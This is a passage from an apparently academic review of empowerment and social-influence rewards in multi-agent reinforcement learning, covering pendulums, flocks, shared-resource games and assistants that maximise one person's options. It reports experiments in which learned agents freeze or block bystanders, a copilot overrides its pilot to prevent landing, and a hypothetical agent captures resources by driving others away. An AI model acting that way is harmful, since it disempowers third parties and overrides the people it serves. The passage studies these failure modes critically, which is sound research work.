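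The best neighbour for an egoistic pendulum is therefore a weak one, so an agent that could weaken its neighbour's motor would have a reason to do so. These agents could not, because the researchers set the torque limits. In the token example, Red could take Blue's means of acting and add them to its own, but a pendulum that starts out stronger cannot build on its advantage. It can restrict the other's movement through the tendon, which is a form of crowding out. But neither pendulum can use up or store anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about resource capture.

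It is also hard to tell how much the weaker pendulum lost. A pendulum counted as "up" if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, so it could lean far over and still count. A weak pendulum might have stayed down even without a strong neighbour, and running the same motor with the tendon cut would show whether it did. It is also unclear whether empowerment caused the dominance. A strong agent rewarded for every second it spent upright would climb too, and the tendon would restrict its neighbour in much the same way.

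Shah and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the pendulums the same. The left pendulum remained egoistic, but the right one now maximised the left one's empowerment. Researchers have also proposed this goal for machines that assist people. The left pendulum rose over a much larger range of torque limits, including some at which it could not rise when both were egoistic. A stronger altruistic pendulum could raise a weaker partner, whereas a stronger egoistic one dominated it.

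The helper can do this partly because the states that give an agent the most control over itself also make it easy for others to move it. Shah and colleagues see this as useful, and suggest that a designer could let a group maximise empowerment and then steer it towards a goal with small signals. They compare this to ants carrying a load, where one ant that briefly knows the way can redirect the whole group. This sensitivity would be less useful to an agent with a hostile neighbour. The formula already counts the neighbour's influence as a loss, but it models that influence as random noise, whereas a hostile neighbour could choose its pushes.

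### A flock that splits

The flock experiment builds on a standard model that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues introduced in 1995. As the review *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) explains, particles move around a square whose opposite edges connect. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of the particles within a certain radius, with some random error. The particles end up moving the same way if they are dense enough and the error is small enough. The order parameter measures this agreement as the length of the average of all the particles' directions. It runs from 0 when the directions are random to 1 when they are all the same.

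In Shah and colleagues' version, neighbours still pulled each agent's heading towards their own. Each of the 125 agents sensed only its own heading, but could also control its angular acceleration, and so how sharply it turned. In the ordinary model, without this control, the order parameter rose to nearly 1 and average empowerment fell steadily. With egoistic control, average empowerment stayed much higher and the order parameter stayed close to 0.

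The egoistic agents' headings still formed a pattern. They began in disorder, formed thin strands, and settled into a band with two streams moving in opposite directions. The order parameter does not capture this pattern because opposite headings cancel out, just as random ones do.

The pull towards neighbours' headings probably explains the streams. If an agent heading the same way as its neighbours turns slightly, their pull soon brings it back. An agent heading directly against its neighbours is more like an upright pendulum, since their pull amplifies a slight turn to either side. Moving against its neighbours therefore gives an agent more control over its future heading.

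A second flock fits this explanation. Shah and colleagues made one of 100 agents an egoistic leader and had the other 99 maximise the leader's empowerment. The 99 gave up their own freedom of direction to align with one another, which gave the leader a group to move against. The leader moved in the opposite direction, and its empowerment rose.

The explanation works less well for agents in the middle of a stream, whose nearest neighbours are heading the same way. Shah and colleagues expect almost complete alignment there, although they did not measure it. These agents may have much less control than agents at the edge, next to the oncoming stream, and the flock's average empowerment would not show such a difference.

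Any crowding out would be mostly local. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly agents' actions affected one another at different distances. On average, agents less than 1.76 units apart affected each other about 700 times as strongly as agents between 1.76 and 3.52 units apart, and the effect was smaller still at greater distances.

Any number of agents can face the same way, so no agent can use up a heading. The result therefore shows that egoistic agents may resist a consensus that would reduce their control, but it doesn't show how they would share something scarce. The comparison with the ordinary flock is also limited because its agents could not steer. Agents that could steer toward their own destinations might also have resisted the common heading.

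### Flocks that stay together

A similar reward had produced the opposite result seven years earlier. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated disc-shaped agents, usually 50 at a time, moving on an endless plane. The agents had no built-in tendency to head in the same direction. Each agent saw the others through a ring of 40 sensors. A sensor registered "dark" if other discs filled more than half of its field of view, and "light" otherwise.

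At each step, an agent could move straight ahead at a normal, slow or fast speed, or turn slightly left or right. For each of these five moves, it worked through the possible continuations up to four steps ahead, reaching at most 156 future positions per move. It assumed that the other agents would fly straight on, and it ignored the rest of any path after a predicted collision. It then chose the move that led to the largest number of different views.

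Charlesworth and Turner call this rule future state maximisation. It is close to empowerment in a deterministic world, except that it counts the views along the way as well as those at the horizon.

The agents formed a tight flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, and collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than a control rate. A reward for variety produced this uniform movement because it depends on the variety of future views. Agents that stay close together can change what they see by shifting their positions, but if they fly apart, they soon have little left to see. The flock was less stable when the agents looked fewer than four steps ahead, and it broke up if they started too far apart or with very different headings. In those cases, they could not foresee the arrangement that would have given them the most views.

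The sensor helps explain why these agents stayed together while the empowerment maximisers split up. An agent that sees only other agents has one view when it is alone, because every direction looks light whatever it does. It needs others nearby to have any options, much like Capdepuy and colleagues' agents that sensed only their neighbours. An agent that senses its own heading can control it when alone, but loses some of that control among aligned neighbours.

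Neighbours can therefore add to an agent's options or restrict them, depending on what it senses. But the two flocks also differed in other ways. Shah and colleagues' agents had a built-in pull towards alignment and counted their neighbours' actions as noise, whereas Charlesworth and Turner's agents treated their neighbours' movements as predictable. Testing both sensors in the same flock would show how much of the difference came from the sensor.

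The sensor alone does not determine the result either. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, agents again maximised the variety of their future views. They formed aligned flocks when they were fast and could turn moderately well, but formed disordered groups or rotating clusters at other speeds and turning abilities. The flocks also became slightly more orderly when each agent expected a little randomness in the others' flight, probably because this made its predictions more accurate. Shah and colleagues' results might therefore also depend on their assumption that other agents will do nothing in the next step.

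In their experiments, each agent's sensor also covers only part of its own state, so the strong pendulum gains nothing from controlling the weak one's angle. If its sensor covered both angles, it might raise the weak pendulum to the top, where it would respond most to the tendon. But the weak pendulum would also respond more to its own motor there, and the strong agent would count that as noise. The strong agent would gain more by lifting its neighbour if the first effect were greater, and by holding it down if the second were. Shah and colleagues leave studying such influence over others to later work.

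In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) combined future state maximisation with an ordinary goal. They simulated 50 agents that maximised the variety of their views, and gave some of them an extra reward for moving in a preferred direction. These agents formed two groups of one, three or five agents each. The groups' preferred directions were at equal angles on either side of the flock's initial heading. The other agents could not tell who had a preference.

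When the preferences were weak, or close to the flock's heading, the flock stayed whole because the agents with a preference would have lost too many views by leaving. With stronger preferences, they drew some of the other agents away with them, and with the strongest they left whether or not anyone followed. Here the ordinary goal broke up a flock that the option-preserving reward had kept together. A departing group could leave the rest with fewer neighbours to see, and so with fewer options, but Turley and Turner measured group sizes, not the variety of views that remained.

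They then added a pull that turned each agent towards the headings of its four nearest neighbours, similar to the one in Vicsek's model. A moderate pull kept more of the flock together. A very strong pull was slightly less effective because it outweighed the reward for varied views, which was the agents' only reason to stay close. The flock could then break into several groups that were each well aligned.

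## Learning agents rewarded for influence in shared-resource games

Turley and Turner gave some of their flocking agents an ordinary goal in addition to an option-preserving reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) started with agents that had an ordinary goal, collecting apples, and gave some of them an extra reward for affecting what other agents did. The apples could run out, and groups with the extra reward collected more of them than groups without it. Jaques and colleagues call this reward a social form of empowerment, but influencing other agents is not the same as having many reachable futures.

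### Apples and a dirty river

The agents played Harvest and Cleanup, two games that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) had used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Each game has five agents, and an agent gets one point for each apple it picks.

Harvest is a version of Perolat and colleagues' apple game. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if there are two and 0.5% if there is one. If there are none, nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if everyone leaves enough apples for regrowth.

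In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each game starts with so much waste that none grow. Cleaning earns no points and keeps an agent away from the field, so each agent does best if another one cleans.

Agents in both games can fire a beam at one another. The agent that fires loses one point, and an agent that is hit loses 50. The beam has no other effect, so agents can punish a rival but can't shut it out of the game, as they can in Perolat and colleagues' version.

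### How overuse develops

In their version of the game, Perolat and colleagues watched overuse develop as 12 agents learned. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so good at picking that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

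The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents learned to fire the beam at one another. Each hit stopped an agent from picking apples for a while, which gave the apples time to grow back. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes this recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably without the beam, so the overuse came from having several agents, not from an inability to learn restraint.

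Agents can overuse a shared resource without any of them gaining much more than the rest. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents that sought only apples in Harvest depleted the common resource. Their total reward rose steeply, peaked and then fell to a much lower level, but their shares remained fairly equal.

Hughes and colleagues tried to prevent overuse by making agents averse to inequality. Some agents lost reward when they earned less than others, which works like envy, and some lost reward when they earned more, which works like guilt. In Harvest, a single envious agent in a group of five could preserve the apples by fining those that picked too many, though the group lost much of its score to fines. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five regularly cleaned the river.

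### The influence reward

Jaques and colleagues' reward compares what another agent is likely to do with what it would have been likely to do if the first agent had acted differently. Suppose agent $k$ acts first and agent $j$ sees the action. The program works out the probability of each action $j$ might take next. It then replaces $k$'s action with others that $k$ could have chosen, works out $j$'s probabilities again for each, and averages them according to how likely $k$ was to choose each action:

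$$p(a^j\mid s^j)=\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)$$

Here $s^j$ is what $j$ observes, and $\tilde a^k$ is an action $k$ might have taken. The average describes how $j$ would behave if it took no account of $k$. The influence reward $c^k$ measures how far $j$'s actual probabilities differ from this average, and adds up the differences for all the other agents:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\big[p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\big]$$

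The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The agent's total reward is $\alpha e^k+\beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its reward from the game and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

As an invented example, suppose $k$ either moves or stands still, with equal probability. If it moves, $j$ goes north 90% of the time, and if it stands still, $j$ goes north 10% of the time. $j$ therefore goes north half the time overall, and $k$ earns 0.53 bits either way. If $k$ moves only one time in ten, a move is a stronger signal and earns 1.79 bits, but standing still earns only 0.04, so the average falls to 0.21 bits.

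Jaques and colleagues prove that this average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

$$I(A^k;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^k}p(a^k\mid z)\,D_{KL}\big[p(a^j\mid a^k,z)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is everything else that affects $j$'s choice, including its memory. Empowerment would be the largest value of this quantity over all the ways $k$ could choose its actions, which is 0.53 bits in the example. The influence reward is closer to effective empowerment because it depends on how $k$ actually behaves, so an agent that could influence its neighbour but always takes the same action gets no influence reward.

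### Why influence differs from having options

In the influence reward, the "sensor" is the other agents' next actions, a difference that matters more than the missing maximum. An agent alone in a field full of apples has many reachable futures but no influence, while an agent with no apples can earn a large influence reward if others respond to its movements.

In the six-token example, a reward for influence changes the incentive to capture resources. Suppose Red is rewarded for how much information its spending gives about Blue's spending. If Red has $r$ tokens and Blue has $b$, Red's reward can't exceed the smaller of $\log_2(r+1)$ and $\log_2(b+1)$. With three tokens each, the reward can reach two bits. If Red takes all six, its reward is zero because Blue has only one possible action. If Red could signal to Blue without spending tokens, its best choice would be to give Blue all six.

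Jaques and colleagues found a similar incentive in a small game where one agent was stuck in a box. A second agent could open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. It never opened the box when its only reward came from apples, but with the influence reward it did so in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. However, the freed agent could not deprive it of apples, so the second agent lost very little by letting a potential rival out.

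An agent may also change others' behaviour a great deal by standing in a doorway or threatening them with a beam, and the formula does not distinguish threats from useful signals. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways. The reward gives an agent a reason to keep others responsive, but not necessarily a reason to leave them free to pursue their own goals.

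### Three experiments

The main experiments tested three ways of rewarding influence:

- **Visible actions.** Between one and four of the five agents earned the reward, and only for influencing the rest. They acted first, and the training program used the other agents' actual policies to calculate their influence. In one control group, agents could see one another's actions but earned nothing for influence.
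- **Messages.** At each step, every agent sent a symbol that the others received at the next step. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbols, while rewards from the game trained all other actions. The control group could send messages too, but without the influence reward.
- **Predictions.** Each agent learned to predict what the others would do and used its predictions to estimate its own influence. It therefore needed no access to their policies. The control group learned to make the same predictions but earned nothing for influence.

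Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on the game's rewards alone. All the agents learned with A3C, a standard algorithm that runs many copies of a game at once. The table gives each group's total reward at the end of training.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game rewards only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
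| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every influence version did better than game rewards alone. Control agents that saw or predicted others' actions without the influence reward also improved, but by less, which helps to show that the influence reward itself made a difference. The influence versions did not consistently beat inequity aversion. In Cleanup, only the version with predictions scored higher, and in Harvest, only the other two did.

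Jaques and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, ran each with five random seeds, and reported results from the best. The weight of the influence reward was one of these settings, so the experiments show that some amount of it helps a group, but not that every amount would. They also averaged the five best combinations for each version, and the influence groups still did better.

In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group scored very well because it had one fewer competitor, so a high total does not prove that agents held back. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. They also multiplied each group's total by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and again the influence groups did best. But neither the total nor the adjusted score shows whether the agents with influence collected more apples than the agents they influenced.

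Jaques and colleagues then trained agents to value one another's apples almost as much as their own. Total scores rose in both games, but the agents' shares were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, every group that scored more than 20 points included at least one agent that earned nothing. An apple is always worth one point, so a group's total does not depend on which agent eats it. The six tokens, by contrast, added less empowerment the more of them an agent held.

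### Signals, and a puzzle in Harvest

Jaques and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to signalling. In one Cleanup group, only one agent earned the influence reward. The others wandered while they waited for apples, but this agent moved only to fetch one. Agents that could not see the apple could therefore infer from its movement that there was one in that direction, and when it stood still, agents at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees and report a similar code in Harvest.

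The message experiment supports this explanation. The agents could ignore messages, and the influence reward did not train their movements. A message should therefore have changed their behaviour only if responding to it helped them score. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that agents listened selectively. Those that responded more to messages tended to get more reward from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that honesty benefited the agents because they met repeatedly. An agent that lied would have lost its influence over time, but might not in a single encounter.

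Signalling explains the improvement in Cleanup better than the one in Harvest. It can help agents in Cleanup decide when to stop cleaning and start picking, but in Harvest, showing others where the apples are could make them strip a patch sooner. Jaques and colleagues infer from the scores that the agents cooperated, since a group can't score highly in Harvest without letting apples regrow. Alternatively, agents that stood still to signal may have picked fewer apples, which would have slowed the depletion of the stock, much as Perolat and colleagues' beam did. Counting the influencers' apples separately would help test this.

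The reward in the version with predictions may also have hindered its agents in Harvest. They were rewarded only for influencing agents they could see, because their predictions about hidden ones were less reliable. Jaques and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to stay close together, whereas Harvest requires them to spread out. This might explain why the version did best of the three in Cleanup and worst in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues also cite earlier work by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, in which computer-controlled opponents rewarded for influence over a player's future state tended to stay near the player.

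The experiments are good evidence that adding a reward for control need not increase overuse. They are much weaker evidence about option-preserving rewards, because the agents picked apples for the game's own reward and earned no influence reward for having apples within reach. In Guckelsberger and Polani's 2014 experiment, by contrast, empowerment alone determined whether an agent ate food or left it in the stock.

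### Later work on influence

Attempts to repeat the result with other methods have been inconclusive. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined empowerment with curiosity, a reward for exploring, and found no clear effect in either game. Heemskerk used a different learning algorithm, PPO, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest even without the extra rewards, so the study is weak evidence about whether those rewards could work. The notes for *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, an open-source version of both games, also report only untuned PPO results and list A3C as untested.

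Other researchers have changed the reward so that it does not encourage harmful influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, describe two predators chasing the same prey. One can help by stepping aside so that the other reaches a better position, or it can get in the way and force the other off course. Getting in the way may have the larger effect, but it makes a catch less likely. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply an agent's influence over its teammates' future states by a number between zero and one, which is larger when the team's prospects have improved. They report average gains of 26.9% over leading earlier methods in simple simulated worlds and 10.1% in StarCraft battles. In a driving simulation, *CARGO* (2026) similarly weights influence by its benefit to the team.

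These methods assume that the agents share a task, which leaves out the conflict of interest in Harvest. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) instead rewards an agent for raising the scores of agents that have raised its own expected score, and for retaliating against agents that have lowered it. Such an agent might leave apples for a considerate neighbour and take them from a greedy one. The reward depends on how each agent has affected the other's score, which empowerment does not measure.

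### The missing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use an empowerment or path-entropy reward itself in a common-pool game. Belikov's proposed predator–prey experiment would come close.

Recent experiments with shared resources have used other objectives. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in more open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent explained that it could rely on the others to clean while it concentrated on harvesting. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language-model agents could store energy privately and draw on a shared, renewable reserve. Each agent's objective was to keep its own electricity running, with no instruction to protect the reserve, and together they took too much from it. Keeping the electricity running may preserve options, but these agents were not rewarded for the number or variety of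 futures they could reach.

An empowerment maximiser in Harvest might guard apples without picking them, unlike an agent rewarded for picking. Suppose its sensor shows only how many apples it has picked, and it could pick up to five from a nearby patch before its horizon. It can then reach six different totals, which gives it 2.58 bits of empowerment. If it picks one now and nothing grows back in time, it can reach only five totals, or 2.32 bits. It would therefore do best to stand beside the full patch without picking anything. Other agents would reduce its options by picking the apples, so it would have a reason to drive them away with Perolat and colleagues' beam. It would then have captured the patch without overusing it, and no agent would eat from it.

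## Assistants that maximise one person's options

An agent guarding apples is rewarded only for its own options, not its neighbours'. Several researchers have proposed instead rewarding a machine for maximising the options of the person it is meant to help. This can work, as when the altruistic pendulum raised a weaker partner. But the reward still covers only one individual. In the six-token example, a machine that maximised Red's empowerment would take Blue's tokens and give them to Red, which is no better for Blue than if Red had taken them. Most experiments with such machines have included only the machine and the person it serves, so they don't show what happens to a third person, such as Blue.

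### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what someone wants before it can help, and a wrong guess can turn it into a hindrance. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", propose skipping the guess. They add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment. An assistant with this reward would clear a blocked hallway and let the person choose where to go, rather than carry them down it.

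In the first test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and only the assistant could move them. One assistant tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates. It always succeeded when the true goal was one of the two, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when it treated every cell as a possible goal. This assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average.

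Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could not see the landing site. Empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the program simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus. But when $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing reduces the pilot's options, so putting too much weight on them can reward the copilot for preventing a landing.

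Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced empowerment with effective empowerment, which a program can estimate from what a person does. This let them train assistants for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that raising a person's effective empowerment guarantees that person a minimum average reward, where the average is over goals spread evenly across all states of the world. The proof covers only one person, and it assumes that the person tends to choose better actions over worse ones, that every state can be reached, and that the time horizon is long. Because the guarantee is an average over goals, someone with a few particular goals could gain influence and still do badly, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulations.

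The same idea now guides some language models that help people write code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) take human-written programs and find the longest stretch of code after a given point that a language model can readily predict. They train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a standard one 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The study did not include other people who depended on the same code.

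### Companions and teammates

Computer games provided an earlier test, with third parties in it. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion that accompanies a player through a dungeon. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_P + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_C + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_T$$

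$\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's. $\mathfrak{E}_T$, transfer empowerment, measures how much the companion's actions could affect what the player senses. The researchers found the weights by trial and error.

In a few small scenes, the companion followed the player through a narrow corridor, although it would have had more options of its own in the middle of a room. It usually stayed diagonally beside the player, where it did not block the way. It shot enemies that threatened the player, even those that were no danger to the companion. When both were under attack, the companion saved itself first if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the next hit would have killed the player.

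The sum leaves out the enemies' options, which suits a game in which the player is supposed to kill them, but it would also leave out a harmless stranger's options. If a stranger were blocking a corridor and the companion could safely remove the stranger, doing so would increase the sum. Guckelsberger and colleagues left shared resources such as health packs to later work.

In a team, each agent can both help and be helped. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) gave agents an extra reward to make them respond to one another. One version rewards transfer empowerment between an agent's action and its partner's next action. Unlike the influence reward, it measures how strongly the partner *would* react. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reliably Re-Acting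 to Partner's Actions* that agents can therefore settle into one good routine and keep the full reward, provided they would still respond to a change.

The other version, joint empowerment, measures how much all the team members' actions together could affect the world. Van der Heiden and colleagues tested it on three agents that each had to reach a different landmark. Adding it to the task reward cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the agents avoiding positions that left them little room to manoeuvre. All three agents shared one task reward, so the experiment showed better coordination within a team but didn't test how the team would treat outsiders.

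### Opening doors and blocking hallways

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximise the choices of another agent, the leader. They tried three measures of choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of those states:

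$$EC_L = H(S_{t+n}\mid A_A,\pi_L,s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy, and $A_A$ is the helper's actions over the same $n$ steps. Conditioning on $A_A$ stops the helper from earning reward just by moving around. Entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment in a deterministic world, but in a random one it also counts variety that the leader did not cause, much as path entropy does.

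Immediate choice covers only the leader's next step. If each action leads to a different state, it equals the entropy of the leader's next action. A leader equally likely to move in any of four directions has two bits of immediate choice, and one that is certain where to go has none. The measure takes little compute, but it can give a leader with an obvious best move the same low score as one that is trapped.

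Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested helpers in two small grids. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to later steps, learned to stand there. In the second, the apple lay at the end of a short hallway, and the leader needed no help to fetch it. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way. But helpers that counted the leader's states only a few steps ahead, while still giving weight to later steps, blocked the entrance and kept the leader from the apple. The hallway was a dead end with few states within reach, so by the helpers' measure the leader had more options outside it.

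Du and colleagues' method was no more reliable on these grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with three horizons, and the helper opened the door only with a horizon of three and kept the hallway clear only with a horizon of one. They suspect that the method's substitute for empowerment partly measured the helper's own options.

The remaining experiments used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents could pick an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the same apple reward as the leader. It learned to cooperate because a leader with a cooperative partner could set off towards several apples, while one waiting alone beside an apple had few useful moves.

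In a game of tag, three adversaries chased a leader, and three helpers could get in their way. The table shows how often the adversaries caught the leader in each episode.

| Helpers | Catches per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Moving at random | 7.12 |
| Given the leader's own reward | 6.94 |
| Rewarded for the leader's choices | 2.87 |

The helpers with the choice reward learned to intercept the adversaries. They probably did better than the helpers with the leader's own reward because the choice reward was easier to learn from. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the leader's reward changed mainly when an adversary caught the leader, whereas the choices available to the leader changed at every step.

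The adversaries earned their reward from catches, so the helpers also reduced that reward by more than 60%. This was unobjectionable because the adversaries were chasing the leader. But the helpers' reward did not depend on whether the agents they blocked were hostile, so they could also have blocked a passer-by who happened to narrow the leader's choices.

### A bystander outside the reward

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. The assistant can do this without ill will or any knowledge of the others' plans.

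They study three agents: a user, an assistant that maximises the user's effective empowerment, and a bystander whose empowerment is not part of the assistant's reward. For each possible assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. The bystander's disempowerment is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is that total, $\pi_A$ is the policy the assistant has learned, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant, in practice one that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the terms used here, it has crowded the bystander out.

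Yang and colleagues prefer this measure to a count of the places the bystander might end up. That count would be high if an assistant could carry the bystander anywhere, even if the bystander's own choices had no effect on where it went.

Their theorem gives a condition under which the assistant does harm. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's empowerment from then on by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. The assistant may choose such actions more often than the reference assistant would in the same states. The total excess over the episode is $\eta$. If everything else the assistant does improves the bystander's position by at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$, the bystander ends up worse off whenever

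$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the assistant makes ten more harmful moves than one acting at random would, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. The bystander then loses at least two bits from the extra moves, so it is worse off overall if it gains no more than 1.5 bits in other ways. The simplest case is a passage that the assistant can close, because closing it can both free the user and shut in the bystander.

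The theorem is close to a tautology, since its condition for the bystander losing is that the bystander's losses outweigh its gains. The user's gain, $\delta_U$, helps to define which actions count but does not appear in the inequality. A designer also can't easily use the condition to predict whether the bystander will lose, because $\eta$ depends on the policy the assistant learns.

The sum can also overstate the harm. The harm assigned to each action already includes its effects on later steps, so Yang and colleagues' definitions can count a lasting harm again at each of those steps. The comparison with $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is therefore safe only if it adds up the gains in the same way. Experiments are needed to measure how often an assistant harms a bystander.

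### Boxes, hallways and the power to freeze

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander can't move boxes or walk through them. Each earns a point for reaching their own goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Their rewards are independent, so one person's success doesn't reduce the other's reward unless they get in each other's way.

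Some assistants stand on the grid and can push or pull only the boxes next to them. Others have no body and can move any box. In some settings, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Yang and colleagues generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each setting. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal with one that worked towards that goal, as an assistant based on goal inference would. According to the appendix, the second assistant could see the goal rather than having to infer it.

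Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the setting. For assistants that worked towards the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. The 27% and 96% figures both came from a setting in which the assistant could freeze the bystander.

The two assistants have different reasons to freeze the bystander. An assistant that helps the user reach a goal can protect the route simply by freezing the bystander, who then cannot step in front of the user. If the assistant only tries to let the user go in many directions, a frozen bystander may be one more obstacle, and moving a box away from the user will often open more directions.

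The random reference assistant probably explains much of the rest, because it can also freeze the bystander. If it picks at random among, say, 14 actions, one of which freezes the bystander for four steps, the bystander spends about a quarter of its time frozen. An assistant that seldom freezes the bystander will look good by comparison, even if it sometimes blocks the bystander with boxes, and one that does so constantly will look very bad. Yang and colleagues take their results to mean that a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily do more harm if it has the right objective. The low rate of 27% is weaker support for this than it seems, because adding the freeze also made the reference assistant worse for the bystander.

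In one layout that Yang and colleagues designed by hand, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned during training to freeze the bystander more and more often. As it did so, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

An assistant with a body can also block a narrow passage by standing in it, and in some settings an assistant can put a box on top of a goal. In the clearest example of blocking, from another hand-designed layout, the user was trapped in a corner and the bystander was in a hallway. The assistant pushed a box to the right, which freed the user but shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. When Yang and colleagues removed the ability to pull, the assistant helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

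The user gained nothing from the bystander's confinement, so the assistant, like the Red that can use only three tokens, had no incentive either to cause or to prevent it. Whether the bystander was confined depended on chance details of the layout and training.

### What the rates measure

The definition counts any loss as disempowerment, however small. Unless the researchers screened out small differences, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would therefore leave the bystander worse off than a random assistant would in about half of all layouts, just by chance. With 100 layouts, a rate near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance could explain a rate of 56% much more easily than a rate of 96%. A rate of 56% could also reflect anything from frequent serious harm to almost none, depending on how much the bystanders lost.

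A random assistant also differs from no assistant, because it pushes boxes around and may block the bystander by accident. If the random assistant restricts the bystander a lot, a learned assistant can reduce the bystander's freedom and still pass the test. A learned assistant can also fail just by leaving the boxes where they were, if the random one happens to clear the bystander's path. Adding a comparison with an assistant that never acts would help to separate these cases.

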